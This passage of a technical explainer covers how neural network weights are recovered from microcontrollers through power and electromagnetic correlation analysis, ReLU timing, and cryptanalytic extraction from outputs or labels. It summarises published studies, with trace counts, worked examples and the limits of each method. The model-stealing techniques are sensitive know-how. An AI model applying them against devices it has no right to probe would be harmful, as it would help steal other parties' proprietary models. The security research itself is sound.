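| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Undefined, as the predictions never vary |

Candidate 5 is wrong but comes close to 3, so a little noise could put it ahead. More inputs would distinguish the two. But, as in the earlier toy example, no input can distinguish a weight from its double as long as the chip stores the whole product.

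This tie mostly affects the first weight of each neuron. A neuron adds each product to a running total, and if the chip stores that total, doubling a later weight does more than shift the total's binary digits. For example, if the total so far is 4 and the input is 5, a weight of 3 gives 19 (10011), which has three 1s, while a weight of 6 gives 34 (100010), which has two. Qaiss and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't help with the first weight, because the total before it is zero.

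The attacker does not know exactly when the chip stores the product, so they calculate the correlation at every point in a stretch of the trace and look for the highest peak. In an experiment that measured power on an unprotected chip, *Make Shuffling Great Again* tested 401 candidates for a single weight at 521 points. A computer can quickly calculate the roughly 209,000 correlations this requires.

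With only a few traces, many wrong candidates match the measurements by chance. In that experiment, both right and wrong candidates had high correlations at first, and it took a few hundred traces to tell them apart. The researchers knew the weight, so they could tell when the attack had succeeded. A real attacker can see only which candidate has the highest correlation and by how much, so they would probably need to keep recording until that lead had been stable for some time.

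### How a chip stores a weight

Weights are usually fractions, and the standard format for them on these chips is the 32-bit floating-point number. It resembles scientific notation, but in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and 23 hold the mantissa, which gives its digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa / 2²³)

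For example, 0.89 is 1.78 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field is 126 and its mantissa represents the 0.78. The table shows how some related numbers look in this format:

| Number | Sign | Exponent | First seven bits of the mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0 | 127 | 0110111 |
| 0.715 (half of 1.43) | 0 | 126 | 0110111 |
| −1.43 | 1 | 127 | 0110111 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 126 | 1100011 |
| 0.890625 | 0 | 126 | 1100100 |

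When a chip multiplies two such numbers, it combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas, then adjusts the result to fit the format. An error in the candidate's exponent therefore does not change the product's mantissa.

A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values. Batina's group looked only for weights between −5 and 5, to two decimal places, which leaves about 1,000 candidates. They could also attack each 32-bit product one byte at a time, because the 8-bit chip has to store it as four separate bytes. The first byte contains the sign and most of the exponent, the second contains the last bit of the exponent and the first seven bits of the mantissa, and the other two contain the rest of the mantissa.

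### Near misses and bad misses

In one experiment, the true weight was 0.89, but the candidate with the highest correlation was 0.890625. This was the closest value the attack could have picked, because it considered only the first seven bits of the mantissa and set the rest to zero. The true weight lies between two values available at this precision, and the other, about 0.8867, is roughly five times as far from it.

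An error of this kind would ruin an attack on a cryptographic key, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. But a weight that is wrong by 0.000625 shifts the neuron's sum by only 0.00125 when the input is 2, and the network will usually give the same answer. Horváth and colleagues credit this attack with a precision of seven mantissa bits, which places a weight within about 0.4 percent of its true value. That may be enough for a working copy, although small errors can build up across the layers of a deep network.

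Some errors are much larger because correlation analysis ranks candidates by how similar their predicted signals are, and two weights can have similar signals without being close in value. If the true weight is 1.43, for example, the candidates 0.715 and −1.43 have the same mantissa, so their products differ from the true ones only in the exponent or the sign. An attacker who chose either candidate would get the weight badly wrong.

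The toy example's problem with doubling therefore also affects floating-point numbers, though slightly less severely. Doubling a weight raises the exponent by one, which can change the number of 1 bits, but often only slightly. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the first weight of each group in a trained network and compared the true weight with the strongest competing candidate that differed only in the exponent. In at least 98 percent of cases, the number of 1 bits in the two products differed by at most one. An attacker with perfect measurements could still distinguish the two weights because the difference varies from input to input, but noise makes this extremely difficult.

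The sign is even harder to recover if the inputs are never negative, as in any layer that receives its inputs directly from a ReLU. Reversing the weight's sign then flips the same bit in every non-zero product, which shifts the predictions for those products by 1 in the same direction. A uniform shift doesn't change the correlation. An input of zero is an exception, because its product has the same number of 1s for either sign, but this hardly helps. When Qaiss and colleagues added thousands of zeros to a simulated attack, the predictions for the weight and its negative still correlated at more than 0.998.

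Using both positive and negative inputs reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, the inputs ranged from −2 to 2 and the attack found the correct weight, 1.43, but the best candidate with the wrong sign scored almost as well.

### How many traces a weight takes

Batina's group recorded 1,000 traces for each floating-point test on the 8-bit chip but did not always need them all. In *SCA Strikes Back*, a short retelling of the 2019 work, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues report that the correct weight becomes identifiable at around 200 traces. The correlations were not very high, partly because the multiplication time varied, which spread the signal over several clock cycles. On the ARM chip, the group recovered a floating-point weight of 2.453 with about twice as many measurements, which added less than a minute of recording.

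The group also attacked a convolutional network that ran on the ARM chip and stored its weights as 8-bit integers. The program first stored each product in a larger temporary variable. An attacker who predicted this value needed about 50,000 traces to find the correct weight, and the correlation was only about 0.1. If the program then converted the product to 8 bits, the attacker could predict the converted value instead, which took about 10,000 traces and gave a correlation of about 0.34.

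With 50,000 traces, a correlation of 0.1 is well above chance, which typically produces correlations of only about 0.004. The attack probably needs so many traces to separate the correct weight from wrong ones that predict almost the same signal.

On the ARM chip, the 8-bit weights needed far more traces than the floating-point one, though the comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different programs and different standards of precision. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, expect 8-bit weights to make extraction simpler because each has only 256 possible values. Having fewer candidates does reduce the calculation, but the number of traces depends on how strongly the chip leaks and how much the candidates' predictions differ.

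### From one multiplication to a neuron

Joud and colleagues tried to recover weights as precisely as the floating-point format allows, and to identify the obstacles to extending a successful attack on one multiplication to a whole network. They used a Cortex-M7, which has dedicated circuits for floating-point arithmetic. They left the chip's package closed, so their results also support the claim by Batina's group that the attack does not require opening it.

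The method first tests combinations of the exponent and the first eight bits of the mantissa, setting the remaining bits to zero. It keeps the best few candidates, which makes it less likely to discard the right value early, and tests more finely spaced values around each of them. It repeats this step several times. In simulations of 5,000 positive weights, the recovered value was within one millionth of the true value in 94 percent of cases at the lowest noise level and 87 percent at the highest.

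The attack on the real chip used 150,000 recorded runs, averaged in groups of 50 to produce 3,000 cleaner traces. Two test programs used the same weight, 0.793281, which the attack recovered with an error of about 0.00000004 in the first program and 0.00000002 in the second. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of this size are about 0.00000006 apart, so the second result matches the stored number exactly and the first matches the number next to it.

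A neuron is harder to attack than an isolated multiplication because the chip stores running totals, so the attacker can find each weight only after recovering the ones before it. Joud and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the order in which the program adds the products, and recovered all four weights of a small neuron with errors below one millionth.

The attacker can also use running totals to find the signs of the weights. Suppose that both inputs are 1 and the first two weights have sizes 2 and 0.5. The total has a size of 2.5 if the weights have the same sign and 1.5 if their signs are opposite, so the attacker can distinguish the two cases and work out which weights share a sign. The signs in the neuron could still all be reversed. The attacker can check this from the output of the ReLU, which is zero if the total is negative and positive otherwise.

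In simulations with little noise, this method recovered the correct sign for 91.6 percent of the weights. But a single wrong sign makes the recovered neuron incorrect, and only 78.8 percent of the neurons, which had between two and eight weights each, had all their signs correct. Neurons in real networks often have hundreds of weights. On the chip, the method worked for the only neuron tested, which had four weights.

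The attacker must next work out which weight belongs to which neuron. The neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so a search across the whole layer finds several correct weights for each input. Joud and colleagues separated these weights by when each one leaked, assuming that the chip calculates the neurons from first to last. They recovered all 20 weights of a five-neuron layer, including their signs. In this experiment they could use negative inputs, as an attacker can in a network's first layer.

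The researchers then built a network with five hidden layers and recovered all 64 of its weights. The largest error was about 7 millionths. The result is less impressive because they had made up the weights instead of training the network, all the weights were positive, and there were no biases.

The traces of this network also showed no easily readable pattern, unlike those of the 8-bit chip. The attacker would need to practise on a copy of the device to find the right part of the trace for each weight, and Joud and colleagues assumed that this had already happened. They also wrote their own program and turned off the compiler's optimisations, so that the chip wrote every intermediate result to memory. A commercial program might keep some of these results inside the processor, where they could leak differently.

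### Why biases are harder than weights

No input ever multiplies a neuron's bias, and Joud and colleagues found in simulations that biases are much harder to recover than weights:

| Largest error allowed | Weights recovered | Biases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 81.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 56.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.000001 | 79.8% | 2.6% |

The figures cover only weights and biases whose sign the attack had already got right.

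They suggest that the cause is floating-point addition. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some or all of the small one. If a calculator kept only four digits, 1,234 + 0.4 would be 1,234, and nobody could recover the 0.4 from the result. A 32-bit number keeps about seven digits, but the same thing happens when the weighted sum is much larger than the bias.

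The low success rate therefore depends partly on the inputs. The researchers chose them at random from a wide range, which often made the weighted sum far larger than the bias. They expect better-chosen inputs to help, but left this to future work. Some programs also start the running total at the bias instead of adding it at the end. An attacker would then have to find the bias before the first weight, which the method cannot currently do.

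### Learning the device's leakage first

The attacks described so far assume a leakage model, usually that the signal rises or falls in proportion to the number of 1 bits. An attacker with a profiling device can measure this relationship instead. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used this approach to recover every bit of a floating-point weight. They measured power consumption, not electromagnetic emissions, so their figures do not carry over directly to the electromagnetic channel.

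The researchers targeted the first weight of a small network on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. In the profiling phase, they recorded 50,000 traces while the chip ran 500 versions of the network with random weights. They knew the first weight and the input each time, so they could calculate the product and sort the traces by its number of 1 bits. For each number of 1 bits, they built a statistical description called a template, which gives the average signal at the five moments when the chip leaked most and how much the noise typically varied around it.

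In the attack phase, the weight was fixed and they treated it as unknown. Each candidate weight predicts a number of 1 bits for each trace, and so points to one of the templates. The attack scores a candidate by how probable the measurements are if its predictions are correct:

score(w) = Σ log p(measurementᵢ | template that w predicts for inputᵢ)

The attacker picks the candidate with the highest score. The noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring templates, so a single trace reveals little about the weight, but the sum over many traces is highly informative.

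To avoid testing billions of candidates, Fillo and colleagues also searched in stages. They began with 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2 and compared only the first 17 bits of the products, because a small error in a candidate usually changes only the later bits. They kept six of the best candidates, refined them using 23 bits, and used all 32 bits for the final choice. In the last stage, they also tested the leading candidate with its sign reversed or its value repeatedly doubled or halved.

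Across 100 repetitions with different selections of traces, the attack recovered all 32 bits in 88 percent of attempts with 73 traces, in 99 percent with 171, and in every attempt with 263 or more.

The wrong candidates that survived longest were the ones expected from the toy example. The true weight was 1.43, and the six candidates left after the first stage were close to 1.43, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and −1.43. In one run, the last digits of the weight were easier to find than its size. Seven traces were enough for the true weight to beat all 1,024 of its nearest neighbours in the floating-point format, but the attack kept choosing a value 256 times too small until it had 446 traces.

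It is unclear how much of this success came from profiling, because Fillo and colleagues did not run an ordinary correlation attack on the same traces for comparison. The unprofiled attack in *Make Shuffling Great Again* recovered the same weight from the same kind of chip, also with a few hundred traces. Its task was easier, since it considered only values with two decimal places and the true weight was one of them, which would rarely be the case for a trained weight. But much of the extra precision in the profiled attack came from the staged search, and Joud's group had used a similar search without templates. The average signal also changed almost in proportion to the number of 1 bits, so the standard leakage model already described this chip well.

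The conditions were also favourable. At the five chosen moments, the correlation between the signal and the number of 1 bits had a strength of 0.74 to 0.93, far above the 0.1 to 0.34 that Batina's group found for integers on their ARM chip. The attack targeted the first multiplication of the run, so the attacker could choose its input and no earlier weight affected it. The researchers also used the same board for profiling and for the attack. A thief would normally have to profile one device and attack another, and two chips of the same model can leak slightly differently. Fillo and colleagues left testing across devices and recovering weights in deeper layers to future work.

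## Can weights be worked out from timing or from which neurons are active?

An attacker can recover a neuron's weights by learning whether its weighted sum is positive or negative for many different inputs, without testing how each product affects the signal. A ReLU neuron is called active when this sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Side-channel researchers have determined whether neurons are active from a chip's timing and emissions, and cryptanalysts have inferred it from the network's outputs.

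### What a change of sign reveals

Suppose that a neuron has a bias of 108 and that all its inputs except one are zero. If the remaining input x has a weight of −3, the sum is 108 − 3x. It equals 3 when x is 35, 0 when x is 36, and −3 when x is 37. In general, the sum changes sign near

x = −b / w

where b is the bias and w is the weight.

One such crossing gives only the ratio of the bias to the weight, because a bias of 36 and a weight of −1 would also cross at 36. But all the weights of a neuron share one bias, so several crossings together narrow down the possibilities. The neuron above comes from an example by Maji and colleagues, in which the weights are integers from −8 to 7 and the bias has 8 bits. Five of the inputs have crossings, at 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14. Only a bias of 108 fits all five, and the weights of those inputs must then be −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8.

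If a weight has the same sign as the bias, raising its input alone moves the sum further from zero, so the sum never crosses zero. The attacker first has to push the sum to the other side of zero with a second input whose weight is already known.

If the weights are fractions, the crossings don't determine their overall scale, because doubling every weight and the bias doesn't move the crossings. This doesn't matter in a hidden layer. If the copied neuron's output is twice as large, the weights that the attacker then finds for it in the next layer are half as large, and the two changes cancel out. Reversing every sign also leaves the crossings in place, but it makes the copied neuron active exactly where the original is inactive, so the copy is wrong.

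### Reading the sign from timing

On all three processors that Maji's group tested, ReLU took a different number of clock cycles for positive sums than for negative ones. An attacker can therefore raise one input from 0 to 255 and note the value at which the duration changes.

This method is too coarse to recover every digit of a floating-point weight, because the inputs are whole numbers. The group used the crossings to find each weight's sign and exponent, and found the mantissa from how long the multiplication took. None of the three processors has floating-point hardware, so software does each multiplication in many small steps, and the time taken depends on the two numbers' mantissas. The group considered 128 possible mantissas, the same seven-bit precision that Batina's group used. On the 8-bit chip, each of the 128 produced its own pattern of durations across different inputs, so the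 attacker could match an unknown weight's pattern to a table prepared in advance. In one example neuron, the five recovered weights were all about four times too large, which is the harmless scaling error described above.

Binary networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1, are even easier to recover. Multiplying by −1 means negating the input, which takes extra cycles, so an attacker can read each weight directly from the timing and needs a crossing only to find the bias.

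Maji's group tried the method on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, running on the 8-bit chip. They recovered all the floating-point weights and biases with errors below 1 percent, and recovered the fixed-point (integer) and binary versions exactly. They also showed that the same operations leak information through their timing on the other two processors, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip, though multiplication times varied less on the Cortex-M0+.

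### When the arithmetic takes constant time

A chip with floating-point hardware, such as the Cortex-M7, normally multiplies in a fixed number of cycles, so the attacker can't find the mantissas by timing multiplications. Integer weights would still be exposed, because the attack on them uses only the timing of ReLU. If ReLU also takes constant time, the attacker can't learn the sign from its duration, so the timing attack fails for integer weights too.

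The sign can still affect the strength of the signal. Maji's group wrote a constant-time ReLU that turns the sign into a mask, a row of bits that are all 1 for a positive sum and all 0 for a negative one. The processor combines the mask with the sum bit by bit, which either keeps the sum or clears it. Both cases take the same time, but the two masks have the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. After about 25 power measurements, a standard statistical test could distinguish positive sums from negative ones.

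### Extraction from outputs alone

Cryptanalysts use the same changes of sign without measuring the chip. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the network as a cipher with its weights as the key. Their attack works because a ReLU network's output changes in straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. If the neuron with the sum 108 − 3x feeds into the output with a weight of 2, the output falls by 6 for every unit of x until x reaches 36, and then stays flat. An attacker who sees the output can find the bend at 36, which cryptanalysts call a critical point.

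With two inputs, x and y, and a sum of 108 − 3x − 2y, the critical points form a line that crosses the x axis at 36 and the y axis at 54. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two weights, 3 to 2. With thousands of inputs, the line becomes a plane in many dimensions, but the reasoning is the same. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer as if it were the first.

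Carlini's group extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the attacker had to know the architecture, be able to submit any input, and see the full numerical output of a network that calculated with 64-bit numbers. The group acknowledge that adding noise or returning only a label would easily stop the attack.

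They also had no efficient way of finding on which side of each line the neuron was active. For a general layer they tried every combination of signs, of which there are 2²⁵⁶ for 256 neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues solved this in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They nudged the input in a direction that changes one neuron's sum much more than the others. The change reaches the output if the neuron is active, but ReLU blocks it if the neuron is inactive. Other neurons disturb the result, so the group repeated the test at 200 points for each neuron. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That experiment recovered only the signs, not the 1.2 million weights.

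These attacks need high precision because they measure slopes, by changing an input very slightly and recording how much the output changes. If the output rises from 0.5000000 to 0.5000003, only one of a 32-bit number's seven digits records the change. A 16-bit number has three or four digits, too few to record it. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by combining all of a network's outputs instead of using one, which helped most at 32 bits. Two further refinements sometimes made the estimates worse at lower precision.

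### Extraction from labels

Many devices reveal only a label, such as "dog" or "car", so the attacker cannot measure slopes. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) instead followed the boundary between two labels. The boundary is flat where no neuron switches and usually bends where one does, so each bend is a critical point. They applied the method to an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

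Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues point out that the attack did not recover the last layer and that it assumed a perfect copy of the earlier layers when attacking each new one. Ito, Miura and Todo raise a more basic difficulty in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Some neurons are active for almost every input and so have almost no critical points. A single neuron of this kind can stop the attack, and finding an input at which it switches becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

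Two papers from 2026 relax other restrictions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* speeds up label-only extraction by several orders of magnitude and extends it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with max pooling. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, by Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, extends extraction beyond ReLU to activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no sharp bend.

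### Reading active neurons from the electromagnetic field

Carlini's group compared a critical point to side-channel information because it reveals an intermediate value in the calculation. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used an actual side channel, electromagnetic measurements, to find critical points.

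Coqueret's group targeted a Cortex-M7 running networks through X-Cube-AI, the chip manufacturer's own software. X-Cube-AI's ReLU takes constant time and uses the kind of mask that Maji's group recommended. The researchers recorded the emissions during ReLU and used an algorithm to sort the traces into two clusters by similarity. The algorithm needed no labelled examples, so the attacker needs no profiling device. The attacker also does not need to know at first which cluster is the active one, because a critical point lies wherever a neuron moves from one cluster to the other.

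To find such a point, the attacker takes two inputs that put the neuron in different states, tests the input halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the state changes. Each step halves the distance, and about 40 readings locate one point. Every critical point gives one equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

It takes about n + 1 of these points to determine a neuron's n weights and bias, except for their scale and overall sign.

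The readings also make the signs easier to determine. By comparing neurons, the attacker can work out which sides of their planes correspond to the same state. This leaves only two possibilities for the whole layer, and the wrong one makes the next layer's equations inconsistent.

Attacking one layer at a time avoids several weaknesses of the output-only methods. The attacker always knows which neuron a critical point belongs to. A pooling layer has no weights, so the attacker can calculate its effect. If a neuron is always active, its ReLU changes nothing, and the attacker can recover its weights as part of the next layer.

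The last layer is still a problem because it has no ReLU. Coqueret's group trained a replacement for it, using the labels that the device had returned. They then compared each copy with the original on image classification, except for the smallest network, which they had trained on random data:

| Network | Parameters | Number format | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of two neurons | 2,059 | 64-bit | 140,000 | 99.5% |
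| Four hidden layers, the design that Carlini's group attacked | 935,370 | 64-bit | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Three larger hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 32-bit | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1, a convolutional network | 5,234 | 32-bit | 400,000 | 88.4% |

The trained last layer caused most of the disagreement. When the group gave the MobileNetV1 copy the original's last layer, agreement rose from 88.4 to 99.56 percent. A network trained from scratch on the same queries agreed with the original only 21.1 percent of the time. The copies could also help with further attacks. About 90 to 99 percent of the adversarial examples made on the three larger copies also fooled the originals.

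These figures assume that every reading is correct. In the group's measurements of 12 neurons, a single trace gave the right state only 85.9 percent of the time. An attacker who needs 40 correct readings in a row would then find a true critical point in 0.2 percent of attempts. Repeating each reading 13 times and taking the majority raises the accuracy to 99.9 percent, and 96.1 percent of the points are then correct. For the largest network, this would require about 870 million recordings, which would take from six weeks to more than a year at the speeds of the *BarraCUDA* recordings. The attacker would also have to deal with the 4 percent of points that are still wrong. Coqueret's group suggest ways to do this but have not tested them.

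Recovered weights are also less accurate in deeper layers. In the 32-bit MobileNetV1, the largest error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. With 64-bit numbers, it reached only 0.00002. The method therefore benefits from precise arithmetic inside the network, even though it does not need precise outputs. The group have not tested quantised networks.

### How the routes compare with correlation analysis

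The attacks differ in what they demand from the attacker as well as in the size of the networks:

| Route | Inputs | Data needed | Example of what it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation analysis | Known | About 200 traces for one floating-point weight on an 8-bit chip, at least 10,000 for an 8-bit weight on an ARM chip | 64 made-up weights in five hidden layers |
| Timing of ReLU and multiplication | Chosen | Up to 256 runs to find one crossing | A two-layer digit classifier |
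| Full numerical outputs | Chosen | 3 million queries | A network with 100,000 parameters |
| Labels only | Chosen | Not comparable, as published counts cover only tiny networks | Four hidden layers with 832 neurons |
| Electromagnetic reading of active neurons | Chosen | 67 million queries with perfect readings | A network with 1.7 million parameters, assuming perfect readings |

Trace counts and query counts are not directly comparable. Correlation analysis can reuse the same recordings for every weight, so a larger network does not necessarily need more of them. In a search for critical points, each input depends on the previous answer, and the attacker must repeat the search for every unknown in every neuron. The first hidden layer of the largest network in Coqueret's study has 512 neurons with 3,073 unknowns each. At 40 readings per unknown, that layer accounts for about 63 million of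 the 67 million queries.

The search also requires inputs that the attacker can adjust in very small steps. If a device accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 255, Coqueret's attacker could not locate critical points as precisely as in the experiments. Maji's method works with such inputs.

Joud's group found biases much harder to recover than weights through correlation analysis. Critical points avoid this difficulty because the equation for a critical point includes the bias as another unknown, so the attacker obtains it together with the weights.

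Noise also affects the methods differently. Correlation analysis combines all the traces before choosing a weight, so one bad trace has little effect, but it can require a very large number of traces. In simulations with realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than ten million to extract just the first layer of a network. A binary search is more vulnerable to a single error, because one wrong reading makes the attacker search the half that does not contain the critical point, and every later reading then refines the wrong answer.

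## How are the two channels combined to recover a whole network?

Correlation analysis requires knowing a layer's inputs. The attacker supplies the inputs to the first hidden layer, but the inputs to every later layer are the previous layer's outputs, which never leave the chip. In their 2019 attack, Batina and colleagues therefore recovered the layers in order, using what they had recovered of each to calculate the inputs to the next.

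### Why each channel needs the other

After recovering the first layer's weights by correlation analysis, an attacker still needs to know the layer's activation function to recover the second layer's weights. The first layer's weights do not show which function follows them, but the time the function takes helps to identify it. Suppose a first-layer neuron's weighted sum for one input is −1. The neuron's output is 0 if the function is ReLU, about 0.27 if it is the sigmoid and about −0.76 if it is tanh. If a second-layer neuron multiplies this output by a weight of 2, the result is 0, about 0.54 or about −1.52. An attacker who assumed the wrong function would therefore predict the wrong signal for every candidate weight in the second layer, and correlation analysis would no longer single out the correct one.

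The timing analysis in turn requires the weights, because the most thorough way to tell sigmoid from tanh is to plot how long the activation function takes against the weighted sum it receives. An attacker can't calculate that sum without the weights.

For each layer, the procedure has four parts:

1. Recover the weights by correlation analysis, using the known inputs.
2. Work out which neurons belong to the layer, in parallel with recovering the weights.
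3. Calculate the weighted sums, and compare how the activation function's duration varies with them against timing profiles of the known functions.
4. Apply the function to the sums, which gives the inputs to the next layer.

The attacker repeats this until the output layer. One set of traces can serve for every part.

Working in this order means an early mistake can spoil later results. Joud and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which one badly wrong weight gives a neuron the wrong output, which misleads the search for the weights in all the following layers. Small errors are less dangerous because rounding can remove them. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated part of a network with 16-bit numbers and changed one weight by the smallest possible step, more than 80 percent of the running totals matched the correct ones again within a few additions.

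### Finding where a layer ends

The neurons of a multilayer perceptron look alike on a trace, so Batina and colleagues found the boundaries between layers by testing whether each new neuron belongs to the same layer as the neurons already recovered or to the next one. In the first case its weights multiply the same inputs as the recovered neurons' weights, and in the second they multiply the recovered neurons' outputs. The attacker searches for the new neuron's weights under both assumptions and accepts the assumption that gives the higher correlation.

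The wrong assumption does worse because the predicted signal depends on both numbers in the multiplication. In a toy example with invented numbers and no noise, a second-layer neuron has a weight of 3. In four runs, it receives 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the first layer, while the network's own input is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The products are 15, 3, 21 and 6, which contain four, two, three and two 1 bits. An attacker who tries every weight from 1 to 7 under both assumptions gets these results:

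| Assumed input to the neuron | Values | Best candidate weights | Highest correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first layer's output | 5, 1, 7, 2 | 3 or 6 | 1.00 |
| The network's own input | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 0.17 |

No weight makes the wrong inputs fit the trace. On a real trace, the gap between the two correlations would be smaller, because noise lowers the higher one and a larger set of candidate weights makes a lucky match under the wrong assumption more likely.

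This test also relies on both channels, because the attacker must already know the earlier neurons' weights and activation function to calculate their outputs.

Sometimes the boundaries are visible anyway. Batina and colleagues' 2021 retrospective, *SCA Strikes Back*, describes the layers of a network with 50, 30, 20 and 50 hidden neurons as clearly distinguishable on the trace. The number of multiplications per neuron differs from layer to layer in this network, which may have helped. If every hidden layer has 200 neurons, each neuron from the second hidden layer onwards performs 200 multiplications, so this count does not mark the later boundaries.

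### Results on whole networks

The 2018 preprint, *CSI Neural Network*, already described the layer-by-layer procedure. Its largest network had hidden layers of only 6, 5 and 5 neurons, and the preprint did not compare an original network with its copy. For the 2019 version, Batina and colleagues attacked three larger networks on the ARM Cortex-M3 and compared how often the original and the copy gave the correct answer.

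The first network is itself a tool for side-channel attacks. It takes 50 measurements from a recording of an encryption device and predicts the Hamming weight of a secret value, from 0 to 8. Testing laboratories use such networks to evaluate security products, so a thief could use a stolen copy to attack other devices. The second network recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The third is a convolutional network that sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It uses Arm's CMSIS-NN library and stores its weights as 8-bit integers.

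| Network | Weights | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Difference in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel data, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 6,050 | 60.9% | 60.87% | About 8 in 25,000 |
| Handwritten digits, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 278,800 | 98.16% | 98.15% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Colour photographs, three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | Not stated | 78.47% | 78.11% | 36 in 10,000 |

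The number of weights follows from the layer sizes. The digit classifier has 156,800 weights between its 784 input pixels and the 200 neurons of the first hidden layer, 40,000 for each of the three pairs of adjacent hidden layers, and 2,000 between the last hidden layer and the ten outputs.

The image network required about 50,000 traces. The group averaged ten runs for each trace to reduce noise, so recording one trace took just over a second. They also had to realign the traces for each neuron they attacked. They give no trace count for the other two networks.

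### What the accuracy figures show

Two networks can be equally accurate without having the same weights or even giving the same answers. The original digit classifier got 184 of the 10,000 test images wrong and the copy got 185 wrong. They could have missed almost the same images or entirely different ones, and if the images were entirely different, the two networks would disagree on 369 of them. For the side-channel network, which is wrong much more often, the two versions could in principle disagree on 78 percent of the test data. The group did not report fidelity, meaning how often the copies gave the same answers as the originals.

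A copied network can perform well even if many of its weights are slightly wrong. Qaiss and colleagues simulated a noise-free attack on a trained eight-layer image network. With 5,000 traces, the copy was about as accurate as the original, at around 84 percent. Even with 150,000 traces, some weights were not exactly right. One reason the copy can still perform well is that ReLU hides some errors. If the correct sum is −1 and the copy's sum is −0.8, both neurons output 0.

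In the 2019 study, the copy of the image network got 36 fewer images right than the original. An attack could recover the network's 8-bit weights exactly, because each has so few possible values, and a copy with every weight and bias correct would give the same answers as the original. Some of the copy's values must therefore have been wrong, unless the group ran the two versions with different arithmetic.

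For the digit classifier, Batina and colleagues also report an average weight error of about 0.0025, which is more informative than the accuracy. In their experiments on single weights, they tested candidates with two decimal places. Rounding a weight to two decimal places changes it by up to 0.005, and by 0.0025 on average, so the reported error is what one would expect if the attack had found the nearest candidate for every weight. Large errors must also have been rare, because an error of 1 in just one weight out of 400 would have added another 0.0025 to the average.

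An error of 0.0025 is negligible for a weight of 0.89, but it is 5 percent of a weight of 0.05. The copy can still work because the errors in a neuron's weights largely cancel out. With 200 inputs all equal to 1, the sum is off by 0.5 if every weight is 0.0025 too high, but typically by only about 0.04 if the rounding errors are as often negative as positive.

### Whether the digit classifier fits on the board

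The Cortex-M3 chip was on an Arduino Due, a widely available development board. The chip has 512 kilobytes of flash memory, where a program normally keeps its weights, and 96 kilobytes of working memory. The side-channel network fits easily because its weights take up about 24 kilobytes in the 32-bit format.

The digit classifier does not fit in the flash memory in that format. Its 278,800 weights would take up about 1.1 megabytes, more than twice the memory's capacity, and those of the first hidden layer alone would take up about 610 kilobytes. 16-bit weights would still be too large, at about 545 kilobytes, but 8-bit weights would fit, at about 270 kilobytes.

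Batina and colleagues do not state the digit classifier's number format, but they note that the image network, unlike their earlier experiments, used fixed-point arithmetic. This suggests that the digit classifier used floating-point numbers. Coqueret and colleagues also list it as a 32-bit network. Batina and colleagues may have run the classifier in parts or connected extra memory, but they mention neither. Their result could still be correct, but other researchers cannot reconstruct the experiment from the published description, and Joud and colleagues report that the code is not available.

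### Biases, signs and later descriptions

Joud and colleagues also point out that the 2019 study does not mention recovering biases. The digit classifier would normally have 810 of them, one for each neuron. An attacker who ignores them can get a neuron's output wrong. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weighted inputs add up to −0.3 and its bias is 0.5, it outputs 0.2, but without the bias it would output 0. Either the networks had no biases, or the 2019 researchers obtained them in a way they did not describe.

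The signs of the weights raise a similar problem. They are hard to recover in layers that receive their inputs from a ReLU, such as the later layers of the side-channel network, and Batina and colleagues do not explain how they found them.

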